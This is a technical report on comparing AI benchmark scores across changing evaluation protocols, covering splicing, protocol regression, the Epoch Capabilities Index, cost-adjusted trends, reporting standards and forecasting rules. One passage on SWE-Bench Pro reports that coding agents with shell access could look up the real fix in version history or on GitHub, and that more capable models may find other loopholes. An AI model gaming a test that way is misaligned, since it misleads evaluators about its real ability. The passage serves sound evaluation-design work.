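Lewis's argument is stronger on how general the acceleration is. Ho and Berg found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they could check. Reasoning models also barely stood out on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. An index with more tests of this kind would probably show a smaller acceleration. The WeirdML results fit Lewis's account, because WeirdML is a single benchmark that distinguishes less sharply between models, but they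 fit Epoch AI's explanations equally well.

METR's data cannot rule out the artefact. Only a few non-reasoning models, such as the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made much progress on the longer tasks, so the tasks and the models changed at almost the same time. Refitting the ECI with only the benchmarks that existed before each model came out would be a better test. Lewis has guessed that the acceleration would weaken only slightly under this test.

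### Three questions about progress

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they hold different things fixed.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do scores improve at the best available setting? | Epoch AI's indexes | A jump in late 2024, then roughly twice the earlier rate |
| How fast does capability improve at a fixed share of human cost? | Capped METR horizons | Doubling about every three months since 2024, with no matching estimate for earlier years |
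| How fast do scores improve at a fixed amount of computation? | Ord's comparison of two Claude models | Gains of 4 to 9 points in four months, a minority of the total improvement |

Ho and Berg's even split does not belong in the last row, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers even with thinking off. The AI Security Institute did address fixed computation by comparing models at matched budgets, and it found that newer models solved more tasks. But its comparisons begin in 2025, so they cannot show whether the trend changed in 2024.

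The acceleration at the best available setting is real in that people could get much better results. Longer reasoning probably explains most of the initial jump in mathematics and science scores, although it worked only because developers had trained models to use it. The faster climb since then looks more like a change in the models, because models that answer briefly have kept improving and the cost of running models on METR's tasks has stayed a small share of the cost of human labour.

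## How can scores from different protocols be put on one scale?

Ord's comparison of two Claude models relied on scores and token counts at several settings. Evaluators usually publish much less. An analyst who has every stored answer can often recompute old scores exactly. With only a few paired scores, the analyst has to estimate the protocol effect, and with no pairs, has to make an assumption about it.

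### Recomputing scores from stored answers

If an evaluator keeps 16 sampled answers to every question for every model in a series, anyone with access to them can calculate single-sample accuracy, pass@k for any k up to 16, and the accuracy of a vote among up to 16 answers, whichever scoring rule the evaluator originally used. Readers with results for individual tasks can also compare models on the same questions. For example, they could use Claude's task-level results to calculate its SWE-bench Verified score on the 477 tasks that OpenAI ran.

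Stored answers can be regraded too. Lewkowycz and colleagues graded Minerva's MATH answers both by exact match with the official answer and with SymPy, a mathematics program that treats 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal. Grading with SymPy raised the 62B model's greedy score from 26.5% to 27.6% and its voting score from 42.2% to 43.4%.

Regrading could matter more for weak older models. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, ten points below random guessing. A more lenient grader would probably raise such scores and make the long-run trend less steep.

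Samples cannot show what a model would have done with tools, a longer token budget or greedy decoding. Outsiders also often can't get the samples. Epoch AI publishes logs for most of its own runs, but it withholds those for MATH Level 5 because of copyright questions and shows only the ten public problems for FrontierMath.

### Rerunning old and new models

If the models are still available, an evaluator can rerun them all under one protocol. Epoch AI does this for its own benchmarks, using published task code and each model's default temperature. It measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 3 points, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not find out which ones. Its 55% is still comparable with its scores for other models, because it ran them all under the same protocol.

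Rerunning every model under the same protocol is not always possible. Google never opened PaLM or Gopher to outside evaluators, so Epoch AI has no results of its own for them. Some older models cannot use a newer protocol. Minerva, for example, had a context length of 2,048 tokens, so it could not use a budget of 32,000. Newer models can also be incompatible with an older protocol. OpenAI's current reasoning models do not accept the temperature setting that greedy decoding needs. *The Price of Progress* also reports that one run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars for some models.

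The common protocol can also change. SWE-bench's maintainers run every model with the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold may not be comparable. Version 1 read commands from the model's text output and set the temperature to zero where possible, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling and does not set the temperature.

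Even a shared scaffold can suit some models better than others. CAIS ran every model it tested on SWE-Bench Pro with a command-line scaffold called Terminus-2 and compared the results with the developers' own figures.

| Model | Developer's score | With Terminus-2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | −7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | −16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | −15.0 |
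| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | −0.2 |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points on the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 with the common scaffold. With 731 public tasks, each score has a standard error of just under 2 points, so chance could explain the Claude differences but not the drops for the two smaller GPT models. A chart made with Terminus-2 is consistent, but it measures how well models work with a bare command line. If developers increasingly train models to use the developers' own tools, the chart will understate the performance customers can get.

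CAIS also hid each project's version history and blocked GitHub's addresses, because an agent with unrestricted shell access could otherwise look up the real fix in the history or download it from GitHub. CAIS warns that more capable models may find other ways around the task. A loophole like this in a common scaffold would exaggerate progress, because newer models are more likely to find it.

### Splicing a series with paired scores

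When only some models have scores under both protocols, their scores provide an estimate of the protocol effect, which a forecaster can use to convert the rest. This is called splicing. Minerva's greedy and voting scores are a good test case. On MATH, voting added 11.3, 15.8 and 16.7 points to the three sizes, but nearly the same amount in log-odds. For the 8B model, the calculation is

ln(0.254/0.746) − ln(0.141/0.859) = −1.08 − (−1.81) = 0.73

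The table gives this offset for every size and benchmark.

| Model | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8k | MMLU-STEM | MMLU-STEM, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 62B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 540B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

MATH has 5,000 test questions, so each of its offsets has a standard error of about 0.05 or less. The three values are therefore consistent with a single offset of about 0.71. The 540B model had fewer votes per problem than the other two, and its offset might have been as high as 0.76 with more votes.

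Suppose a new model scores 60% on MATH with voting, and a forecaster wants its greedy score. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41. Subtracting the 0.71 adjustment for voting leaves −0.30, which converts back to a greedy score of 42.5%.

The three offsets have a standard deviation of only 0.02, but with so few models, a 95% prediction interval for a fourth model's offset is about ±0.10. Adding the chance error in the 60% score makes it ±0.11, so the greedy score probably lies between 40% and 45%. This assumes that voting affects the new model's score as it would another Minerva model's. If the offset could be anywhere in the table's range, 0.33 to 0.94, the greedy score could be between 37% and 52%.

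GSM8k shows how a splice can go wrong. If Lewkowycz and colleagues had published only the voting score for Minerva 540B, 78.5%, a reader could have estimated its greedy score from three other models with both scores. The two smaller Minerva models have offsets of 0.72 and 0.68, and PaLM 540B, which scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting, has an offset of 0.81. The average offset, 0.74, predicts a greedy score of about 64% for Minerva 540B, but its actual score was 58.8%. The estimate would therefore have put Minerva 540B 7 points ahead of PaLM 540B instead of 2.3.

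The 95% prediction interval runs from 56% to 71%, which includes the true score. It also shows that Minerva's lead over PaLM might be close to zero. A forecaster who plotted only the central estimate would have missed this and shown the lead as three times its true size.

The larger offset for Minerva 540B is probably real. It exceeds the 62B model's by 0.26, with a standard error of at most about 0.12, and it came from fewer votes (40 instead of 100). The low value of 0.54 on OCWCourses means little because that benchmark has only 272 problems.

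The offset on MMLU-STEM also includes the benefit of writing out the reasoning, because the prompt changed along with the voting. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, which distorts log-odds near that level. The last column of the table shows the offsets after rescaling each score to (p − 0.25)/0.75, so that guessing counts as zero. These offsets no longer rise with model size and are closer to those on MATH, so much of the apparent difference between the benchmarks came from the scale.

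An offset also applies only to the pair of protocols that produced it. If the forecaster wanted single-sample accuracy at temperature 0.6 instead of a greedy score, the offset for the 62B model on MATH would be 0.95 instead of 0.70. Errors build up when a series changes protocol more than once. After three splices, each uncertain by ±0.10, the scores at the far end of the series are uncertain by about ±0.17 if the errors are independent.

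### What American schools learned from a false drop in reading

Educational testers have long collected paired scores on purpose. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American students. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds, but not among 13-year-olds. Rothman reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988) that the assessment's director found the drops "unbelievable". Officials asked test publishers and states whether other reading tests had shown similar declines, and none had.

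The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, looked for a cause. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the many small changes in how the test was given, and concluded that the existing data were not enough to measure the effects of those changes.

Experts had to rely on judgement in the meantime, and they disagreed. A 15-member government panel noted that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. Rothman's *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (1988) reports that most of the panel blamed the decline in scores on such changes. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the decline was real and pointed to a shift away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman,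 Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

In 1988, the assessment ran a bridge study to separate the effect of changes in the test from changes in reading ability. It gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to samples of students from the same population in the same year, so a difference between their average scores would measure the effect of the changes to the test.

*‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The analysts' report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The analysts still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and officials left them out of the published trend.

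NAEP then kept two assessments. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, explains that the main one could change with ideas about teaching, while the long-term trend assessment reused the same booklets and procedures. In 2004, however, officials had to change the long-term assessment too, dropping its tape-recorded instructions and allowing accommodations for students with disabilities. They ran the old and new versions side by side that year, and Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, reports that the results differed by just a few points.

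Keeping the questions fixed does not guarantee a stable measure either. Kolen describes a science question on acid rain that became easier during the 1980s, presumably because the subject was in the news. A benchmark question whose answer has spread across the internet has the same problem.

Bridge studies are easier with AI models than with students. Taking one version of a test may improve a student's score on the second, so NAEP needed separate samples and could measure only an average effect. A model can run under both protocols without the first run affecting the second, which gives a separate estimate for each model. But the 1988 study measured only how the change affected students that year, and rerunning today's models likewise doesn't show how a protocol would have affected models that no longer exist.

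### Regression with a protocol term

With many models but few pairs, a forecaster can fit all the scores together. For model m under protocol p, the equation is

log-odds of the score = θₘ + γₚ + δₘₚ + error

Here θₘ is the ability of model m, γₚ is the average effect of protocol p, and δₘₚ is the interaction, the extra amount by which protocol p helps or hurts model m. Setting γ to zero for the old protocol makes it the baseline for the other values.

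The equation can separate ability from protocol only if at least one model has been tested under both protocols. Suppose models A and B have log-odds of −1.0 and −0.5 under the old protocol, and C and D have 0.7 and 1.2 under the new one. If the new protocol adds nothing (γ = 0), C's ability is 1.2 higher than B's. If it adds 0.7, C's ability is 0.0 and each model is 0.5 better than the one before. Any value of γ fits these four scores perfectly. But if B is also tested under the new protocol and scores 0.2, γ is the difference between its two scores, 0.7.

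If every developer switches protocols at the same time and nobody reruns an old model, that fifth score does not exist. More models won't help, because adding any number to γ and subtracting it from the ability of every new model leaves the fit unchanged. A forecaster can get an answer by assuming ability follows a straight line, but the regression will then treat any jump at the switch as a protocol effect. For September 2024, it would attribute the whole jump to longer reasoning, even if better training had caused half of it.

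It helps a little if developers change protocols at different times. If one developer switches in March and another in September, the forecaster can compare how their scores moved in between. This works only if the two companies' models would otherwise have improved equally, which is a strong assumption with only two companies and a few releases.

NAEP's trend data include the links this method needs, because some years have scores both with and without testing accommodations. NAEP Validity Studies' *NAEP Trends* (2021) uses those years to separate the effect of accommodations from the trend. It fits average scores to a straight line over time, plus a shift for years in which students could have accommodations. None of the estimated shifts was statistically significant, but that does not make them negligible. In mathematics for 17-year-olds, the estimated shift was −2.4 points, as large as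 16 years of change at the estimated trend of 0.15 points a year. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero, so the data provide little information about the shift or the trend.

The interaction is harder to estimate than the average effect. A pair of scores from one model gives one number, which combines γ, that model's δ and chance. Pairs from several models show whether the effect varies. In CAIS's tests, moving from the plain scaffold to Codex CLI added 0.60 log-odds for GPT-5.4 nano, 0.50 for mini and 0.17 for the full model. Using the average of 0.42 for all three would understate the effect for nano by 0.18 and overstate it for the full model by 0.25.

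A forecaster can let the protocol's effect depend on a model's ability or release date, which adds only one parameter instead of one for each model. This would capture much of the pattern in the GPT-5.4 results, but it could not describe a scaffold that suits one company's models and not another's.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The methods described so far work within one benchmark, but item response theory, which NAEP has used since the 1980s, can connect different tests. In its simplest form, called the Rasch model, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is σ(θ − β), where θ is the person's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. People who answer different questions can still be compared if enough others have answered both sets.

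Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar idea to whole benchmarks, and their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is small if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

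Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 27% on the first, so its capability is −1, and model B scores 73%, so its capability is 1. Model B links the two benchmarks because it is also tested on the second, where it scores 27%, so the second benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model C is tested only on the second benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 3. C is therefore four units above A, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. In practice the slopes are unknown too, and estimating them requires more shared models.

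Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. Adding the same number to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

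Epoch AI now uses 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It rescales scores so that guessing earns 0% and a perfect model would earn 100% despite errors in the answer key. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its Tier 1 to 3 problems, so a raw score of 40% on those problems becomes 40/57, or 70%.

The equation has no term for the protocol. If every model on a benchmark gets the same help from the protocol, the benchmark looks easier, which doesn't distort the capability estimates. But if only newer models get that help, the gain shows up as higher estimated capability. Using many benchmarks dilutes this effect when it is limited to one of them. If a model has ten equally informative scores and a protocol change raises one by 0.7 log-odds, its estimated capability rises by only about 0.07. But longer reasoning raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so averaging won't remove this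 effect.

When a model has several scores on a benchmark, Epoch AI uses the highest across effort levels and hosting companies to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This suits a chart of the best available results and avoids penalising a model for a faulty host.

Epoch AI's index uses each model's best score on each benchmark, so it does not measure progress at fixed computation. Suppose two models would score the same with any given number of tokens, but the newer one has an extra setting that allows ten times as many. The newer model will rank higher. A model's best scores may also come from different settings on different benchmarks, so its position in the index may not match any single setting a customer could choose. To track progress at fixed computation, Epoch AI would have to enter each setting as a separate model and compare settings that use similar amounts of computation.

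Agreement between indexes doesn't resolve differences in protocol. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to results on individual agent tasks, and its ranking of 74 models broadly matched the ECI's. But the paper kept only the most successful scaffold for each model and benchmark, so both rankings are based on the best results.

Ho and colleagues also note that one number cannot describe a model that is strong at coding and weak at vision, as Claude models tend to be, and that a pooled index does not reliably detect breaks in a trend. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The simulations varied the noise and the length of the series but not the protocol, so a change of protocol partway through would be a further source of false detections.

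### A separate benchmark for each protocol

The ECI's equation can account for a known change of protocol if the forecaster enters the old and new versions as separate benchmarks, so that each gets its own difficulty and slope. Epoch AI does this with the two versions of FrontierMath, although their questions also differ.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses archived results from Artificial Analysis to detect benchmark changes systematically. It starts a new version of a benchmark when more than half of the models present in two successive snapshots have changed score, with a median change of at least one percentage point. Dropping versions with fewer than 15 models leaves 40 versions of 33 measures. The rule can detect unannounced changes, but only when the evaluator reruns old models. If a developer raises the effort level for its new model without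 updating its old scores, the rule misses the change.

Giving each protocol its own slope can account for some interactions between model and protocol. GPT-5.4 leads nano by 0.54 log-odds with the plain scaffold and by 0.10 with Codex CLI. Treating the two scaffolds as separate benchmarks would let the same difference in capability fit both leads, with Codex CLI's slope about a fifth of the plain scaffold's. A simple protocol term could not fit both. But separate slopes would not explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did better with CAIS's plain scaffold than in Anthropic's own test, because a benchmark's slope is the same for every company's models.

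The method needs more data than estimating a single offset does, because each new version adds two unknowns. Ho and colleagues note that difficulty is especially uncertain for new benchmarks on which few models have done well. It would also be especially uncertain for a strict new protocol in its first months.

Another problem is that entering a model's scores on both versions of a benchmark gives the same questions twice the weight. Epoch AI avoids this by using only the newer FrontierMath score when a model has two. But dropping the older scores removes the most direct link between the versions, which can then be compared only through models' scores on other benchmarks. A better solution would be to keep both scores and give each half the weight.

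If all benchmarks change protocol together and no model has scores from both periods, treating the versions as separate fails for the same reason as the regression. The data fall into two unconnected groups, and the distance between them cannot be determined.

### Comparing models at the same cost

When protocols differ mainly in how much computation models use, an evaluator can replace the single score with a score–compute curve. The evaluator runs each model with several token budgets and plots its scores against tokens per problem, usually on a logarithmic scale. The following figures are invented.

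| Tokens per problem | Old model | New model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| 100,000 | 45% | 70% | 25 |

If the developer published the old model's score at 10,000 tokens and the new one's at 100,000, the chart would show a gain of 30 points. When both models have the same token budget, the gain is 5, 15 or 25 points, depending on the budget. A forecaster who wants a series at fixed computation therefore has to choose one budget and use it for every model.

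The curves also show how many tokens each model needs to reach a given score. The new model reaches 45% with roughly 3,200 tokens, about 30 times fewer than the 100,000 the old one needs. This comparison is not possible for scores above 45%, which the old model never reached.

Tokens are an imperfect unit, since a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Money is easier to compare across companies. *The Price of Progress* combined Epoch AI's token counts with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate what each model cost to run on three benchmarks. It then fitted two equations:

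log-odds of the score = a + b × time

log-odds of the score = a + b × time + c × log(cost)

In the first, b is the ordinary yearly trend, and in the second it is the trend among models that cost the same to run. The table gives both trends for models on the price–performance frontier, meaning that no earlier model was both cheaper and better. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly trend (log-odds) | Trend at equal cost | Reduction |
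|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 48% |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 ± 0.63 | 2.20 ± 0.21 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 ± 0.57 | 0.89 ± 0.33 | 19% |

On GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. The reductions on the other two benchmarks are small relative to their standard errors, so they could be zero or much larger.

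The results also depend on which models are included. For the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, the trend is 1.00 with or without the cost adjustment. For the five that set records on the mock AIME, the estimated effect of cost is negative, which taken literally would mean that spending less improves the score. Samples this small cannot separate the trend from the effect of cost. In the larger samples, a model whose price changed appears more than once, so the standard errors may be too small. The GPQA Diamond sample, for example, has 138 data points from 93 models.

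*The Price of Progress* also tried a simpler method that needs no equation, tracking the best score over time below a fixed cost limit. On GPQA Diamond, those scores levelled off. On the mock AIME, models costing $0.10 to run matched the scores of $1 models about three months later. Both methods suggest that spending mattered more on GPQA Diamond than on the mock AIME.

Neither method holds the protocol fixed. The cost coefficient comes mostly from comparing different models, so it mixes the effect of longer reasoning with that of larger models, which cost more per token. A fixed dollar budget also buys more computation every year. Among open models on the GPQA Diamond frontier, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better models and software.

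Cost adjustment can correct for protocol changes that make a run more expensive, such as more votes, longer reasoning or larger budgets. It can't correct for a new grader, a missing set of tasks or a scaffold that works better at the same cost. Those changes still require running at least one model under both protocols.

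## What should a score series record, and how should forecasters use it?

Correcting a score for its protocol requires knowing the protocol, but most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked left out the token and turn limits. A short record of the protocol beside each score would supply much of this missing information.

### A minimum record

The table below is such a record for the best AI score on RE-Bench at the end of 2024. METR built RE-Bench from seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster. Matching the starting code earns 0 and matching an expert's reference solution earns 1. The entries come from *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), a report on the forecasting survey that Epoch AI later reviewed. An empty cell means that the report does not give the detail, though METR may have published it elsewhere.

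| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.61 |
| Model version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version |
| Questions used | The original seven tasks |
| Samples drawn | 128 attempts per task |
| Selection rule | Best attempt according to the benchmark's own scoring functions |
| Temperature | |
| Reasoning effort | Not applicable |
| Token limit | |
| Time limit | 30 minutes per attempt |
| Tools | Running code and reading the results |
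| Internet access | |
| Scaffold | Modular |
| Scaffold version | |
| Repeats of the whole procedure | |
| Cost | About $1,300, probably per task |
| Evaluator | METR |
| Source | Survey materials |

Even with five blanks, the record is useful because it shows how test conditions differed between similar scores. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.60, about the same as Claude, but it used a different scaffold and had half of Claude's total time, split into 16 attempts of two hours each. Its run cost about $600, less than half the cost of Claude's.

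The cost field can also expose a faulty run. On Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, one o3 entry scored 0% in a single run that cost $585.71. One DeepSeek R1 entry scored 0% for $4.16, and another R1 entry scored 6% for $146.71. Although both scored 0%, the o3 run probably did a lot of work that the grader could not credit, while the $4.16 DeepSeek run may have barely started.

Some limits take more than one number to record. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI ends a run at 1,000,000 tokens but makes the model submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. The record can still be short. Epoch AI (2026) describes the main limits of its FrontierMath Erdős evaluation, a set of research problems, in one sentence: one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

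### Reporting standards since 2025

Several recent standards cover most of these fields. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to report their prompts, sampling settings, tools, scaffold and resource limits. Its minimum requirements are easy to meet, because a developer can satisfy several of them with one general statement about its evaluations. OpenAI's general note on effort levels for GPT-6 Astra is an example.

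*Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common file format for results. Each file records who ran the test, the generation settings, how they computed the score and, where available, the model's output on each question. Other people can use those outputs to rescore the run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to log the settings they actually used, including failures and retries, and to date and justify every departure from their plan. Readers could then see from the log if an evaluator had planned ten trials, lost some to server faults and reported five.

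Government bodies have mostly issued guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on a draft until March 31, 2026, and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, accepts that disclosure will vary because developers, governments and outside testers have different interests.

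NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document and referred readers to NIST, METR and others, though it noted that many of its practices also apply to agents. Evaluators most need a common standard for agent evaluations, because scaffolds and budgets affect agents' scores more than almost anything else.

### Rules for the chart

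A chart should have at least two lines. One should show scores under a single fixed protocol, to track changes in the models. The other should show the best result anyone has obtained under any protocol, to track what was possible on each date. Each point on this second line should have a label. Nobody should connect a point on one line to a point on the other.

When evaluators change the fixed protocol, they should end its line and start a new one. They should label the gap with the date and the fields that changed, and plot a few models on both lines so that readers can see the protocol effect. They should keep the old line available. If someone corrects a score, they should also keep the old value visible, with the date of the correction. Otherwise a forecaster who downloads the data twice could get two different trends and not know why.

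Epoch AI follows most of these rules. Its changelog for SWE-bench Verified lists the February 2026 upgrade and three smaller updates over the next month, including a fix to how it counted Google models' reasoning tokens. For each smaller update, Epoch AI says it does not expect existing scores to change. Its default chart starts at the upgrade, which keeps the two protocols separate but hides the earlier history.

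Epoch AI documented its revision of FrontierMath better. On June 12, 2026, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* breaks these numbers down by tier and links to the old version. According to its benchmarking page, Epoch AI also plans to link every run to the exact code revision it used, because the code it publishes now may differ slightly from the code it ran.

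The SWE-bench leaderboard prints the scaffold's version number beside each score, but SWE-bench's maintainers warn that the number covers a larger body of software, so a new version may not reflect any relevant change. Adding a line about the expected effect on scores, as Epoch AI does, would solve this. The leaderboard is closer to the two-line rule than Epoch AI's default chart is, because readers can switch between a list of models run in one minimal scaffold and a list of all submitted agents.

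An index needs a version number as well, because its maker can change the tests inside it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its index, built from nine tests, most of which have their own version numbers.

### The case for independent testing

Developers have an incentive to choose settings that favour their own model, and they have little time before a launch to rerun other companies' models. An outside tester could instead receive the model about a week before release, run it once in a standard setup and once in a setup of the developer's choice, and publish both scores on release day. The standard scores would allow comparisons between companies. The gap between a model's two scores would show how much its developer's setup adds.

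Parts of this already exist. ARC Prize publishes two scores for ARC-AGI-3. In February 2026, Epoch AI added Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to its SWE-bench setup as alternatives to its own scaffold. SWE-bench's maintainers ran a full set of current models that month. Willison (2026) welcomed this in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the labs had not reported the results themselves. NIST also has a testing programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, uses data that models have not seen, which mainly addresses leaked questions.

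Cost is the obvious objection. Vals AI, an independent tester, lists $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, or an affordable $645 or so for all 500 tasks. But a hundred research problems at $300 each could cost $30,000 for one model in one setup. Staff time adds to the cost. For open models, Epoch AI says that finding a host that runs the model correctly is laborious and a main cause of delay.

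Testers can limit costs by concentrating on agent benchmarks. Published GPQA Diamond scores already agree closely with Epoch AI's, so running that benchmark again would add little. When a protocol changes, testers can also rerun only a few older models.

AI testers could keep a standard setup for a year, run the old and new versions side by side once, and then switch. This could address the concern some developers might have that a standard setup would freeze methods that soon go out of date. Euro NCAP has dealt with the same problem in car safety testing by changing its crash tests repeatedly since 1997 and marking ratings from different periods as not comparable. SWE-bench's maintainers allow general fixes to their scaffold but do not tune it for higher scores.

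Under-elicitation, or getting less from a model than it can do, is harder to deal with. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the frontier. It also warns that tailoring a scaffold to each model risks optimising for the test. The developer-chosen run reduces under-elicitation but carries that risk, so testers should probably insist on a setup that customers can use. They should make an exception when testing for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will not keep to the standard product.

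### How a forecasting question fixes the protocol

A forecasting question also needs a protocol to determine which scores count. Participants in the AI 2025 survey predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The organisers allowed tools, scaffolds and other aids if the AI had no systematic unfair advantage over the human baseline and its computation cost no more than paying a person to do the same task equally well.

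The survey's rules allowed pass@k on RE-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified. They allowed it on RE-Bench because the human experts could also see their scores while they worked, according to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a prediction market that copied the survey's rules. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* explains that the rules excluded it there because a programmer fixing a bug does not normally have the tests that will be used to judge the fix.

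These rules are more careful than most, but they left a lot open:

- The wage condition limits money, not tokens or attempts, so falling prices loosen it during the year. Applying it also takes guesswork. The 24% that the survey gave for o3 on FrontierMath was the organisers' own interpolation from cost estimates.
- The SWE-bench rules do not mention subsets of the tasks, such as the one OpenAI used.
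- They also do not mention best-of-n with a selector that never sees the hidden tests. In May 2025 the organisers put the record at 70%, which was probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with a selector.

The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the organisers resolved it at 1.13 using Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of them. The median forecast of 1.1 looks almost exactly right, although the average maximum score depends on which tasks are included. The estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. For five tasks, the average maximum could be between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are dropped. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten 1.13 if tested.

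How accurate a forecast looks can depend on an unstated scoring rule, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared this with a best score of 74.5%, a miss of 10.5 points. But OpenAI's codex-1 had scored 83.9% when a success in any of eight attempts counted, which would reduce the miss to about one point.

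A tighter question might be "What share of all 500 tasks will the best model solve on its first attempt in mini-SWE-agent 2.x, at any effort level and for at most $5 per task, in runs by SWE-bench's maintainers?" It would need a fallback, such as using the last score under version 2 if the maintainers move to version 3. A companion question could cover the best published score under any protocol.

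### Did a changing baseline mislead the SWE-bench forecasters?

When the survey opened on November 30, 2024, the best SWE-bench Verified score was 55%. OpenAI announced o3 in December with a score of 71.7%, and the organisers updated the survey's reference numbers several weeks after it opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the outcome was 80.9%.

In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues explained that they did not count the 71.7% score because it was the best of five attempts. At least some respondents had therefore started from a score that the question's rules excluded.

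Going from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of 1.06 in log-odds. Adding the same gain to 62%, the best eligible score at the end of December, gives a forecast of 82.5%, which is close to the outcome, so the choice of starting score might seem to explain the overshoot.

But nothing shows that the forecasters reasoned this way. Of the 413 on the leaderboard, 138 had predicted before o3, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Comparing their forecasts with later ones would not settle the question, because o3 was also real evidence of how good models had become. Some respondents still used 55% as their starting point, which would have pulled the median down. Epoch AI read the written explanations and found other reasons for high forecasts. Respondents expected reasoning models to suit coding tasks, companies to optimise for a prominent benchmark, and scores to climb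 quickly towards a ceiling near 90%. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and that the miss might even be chance.

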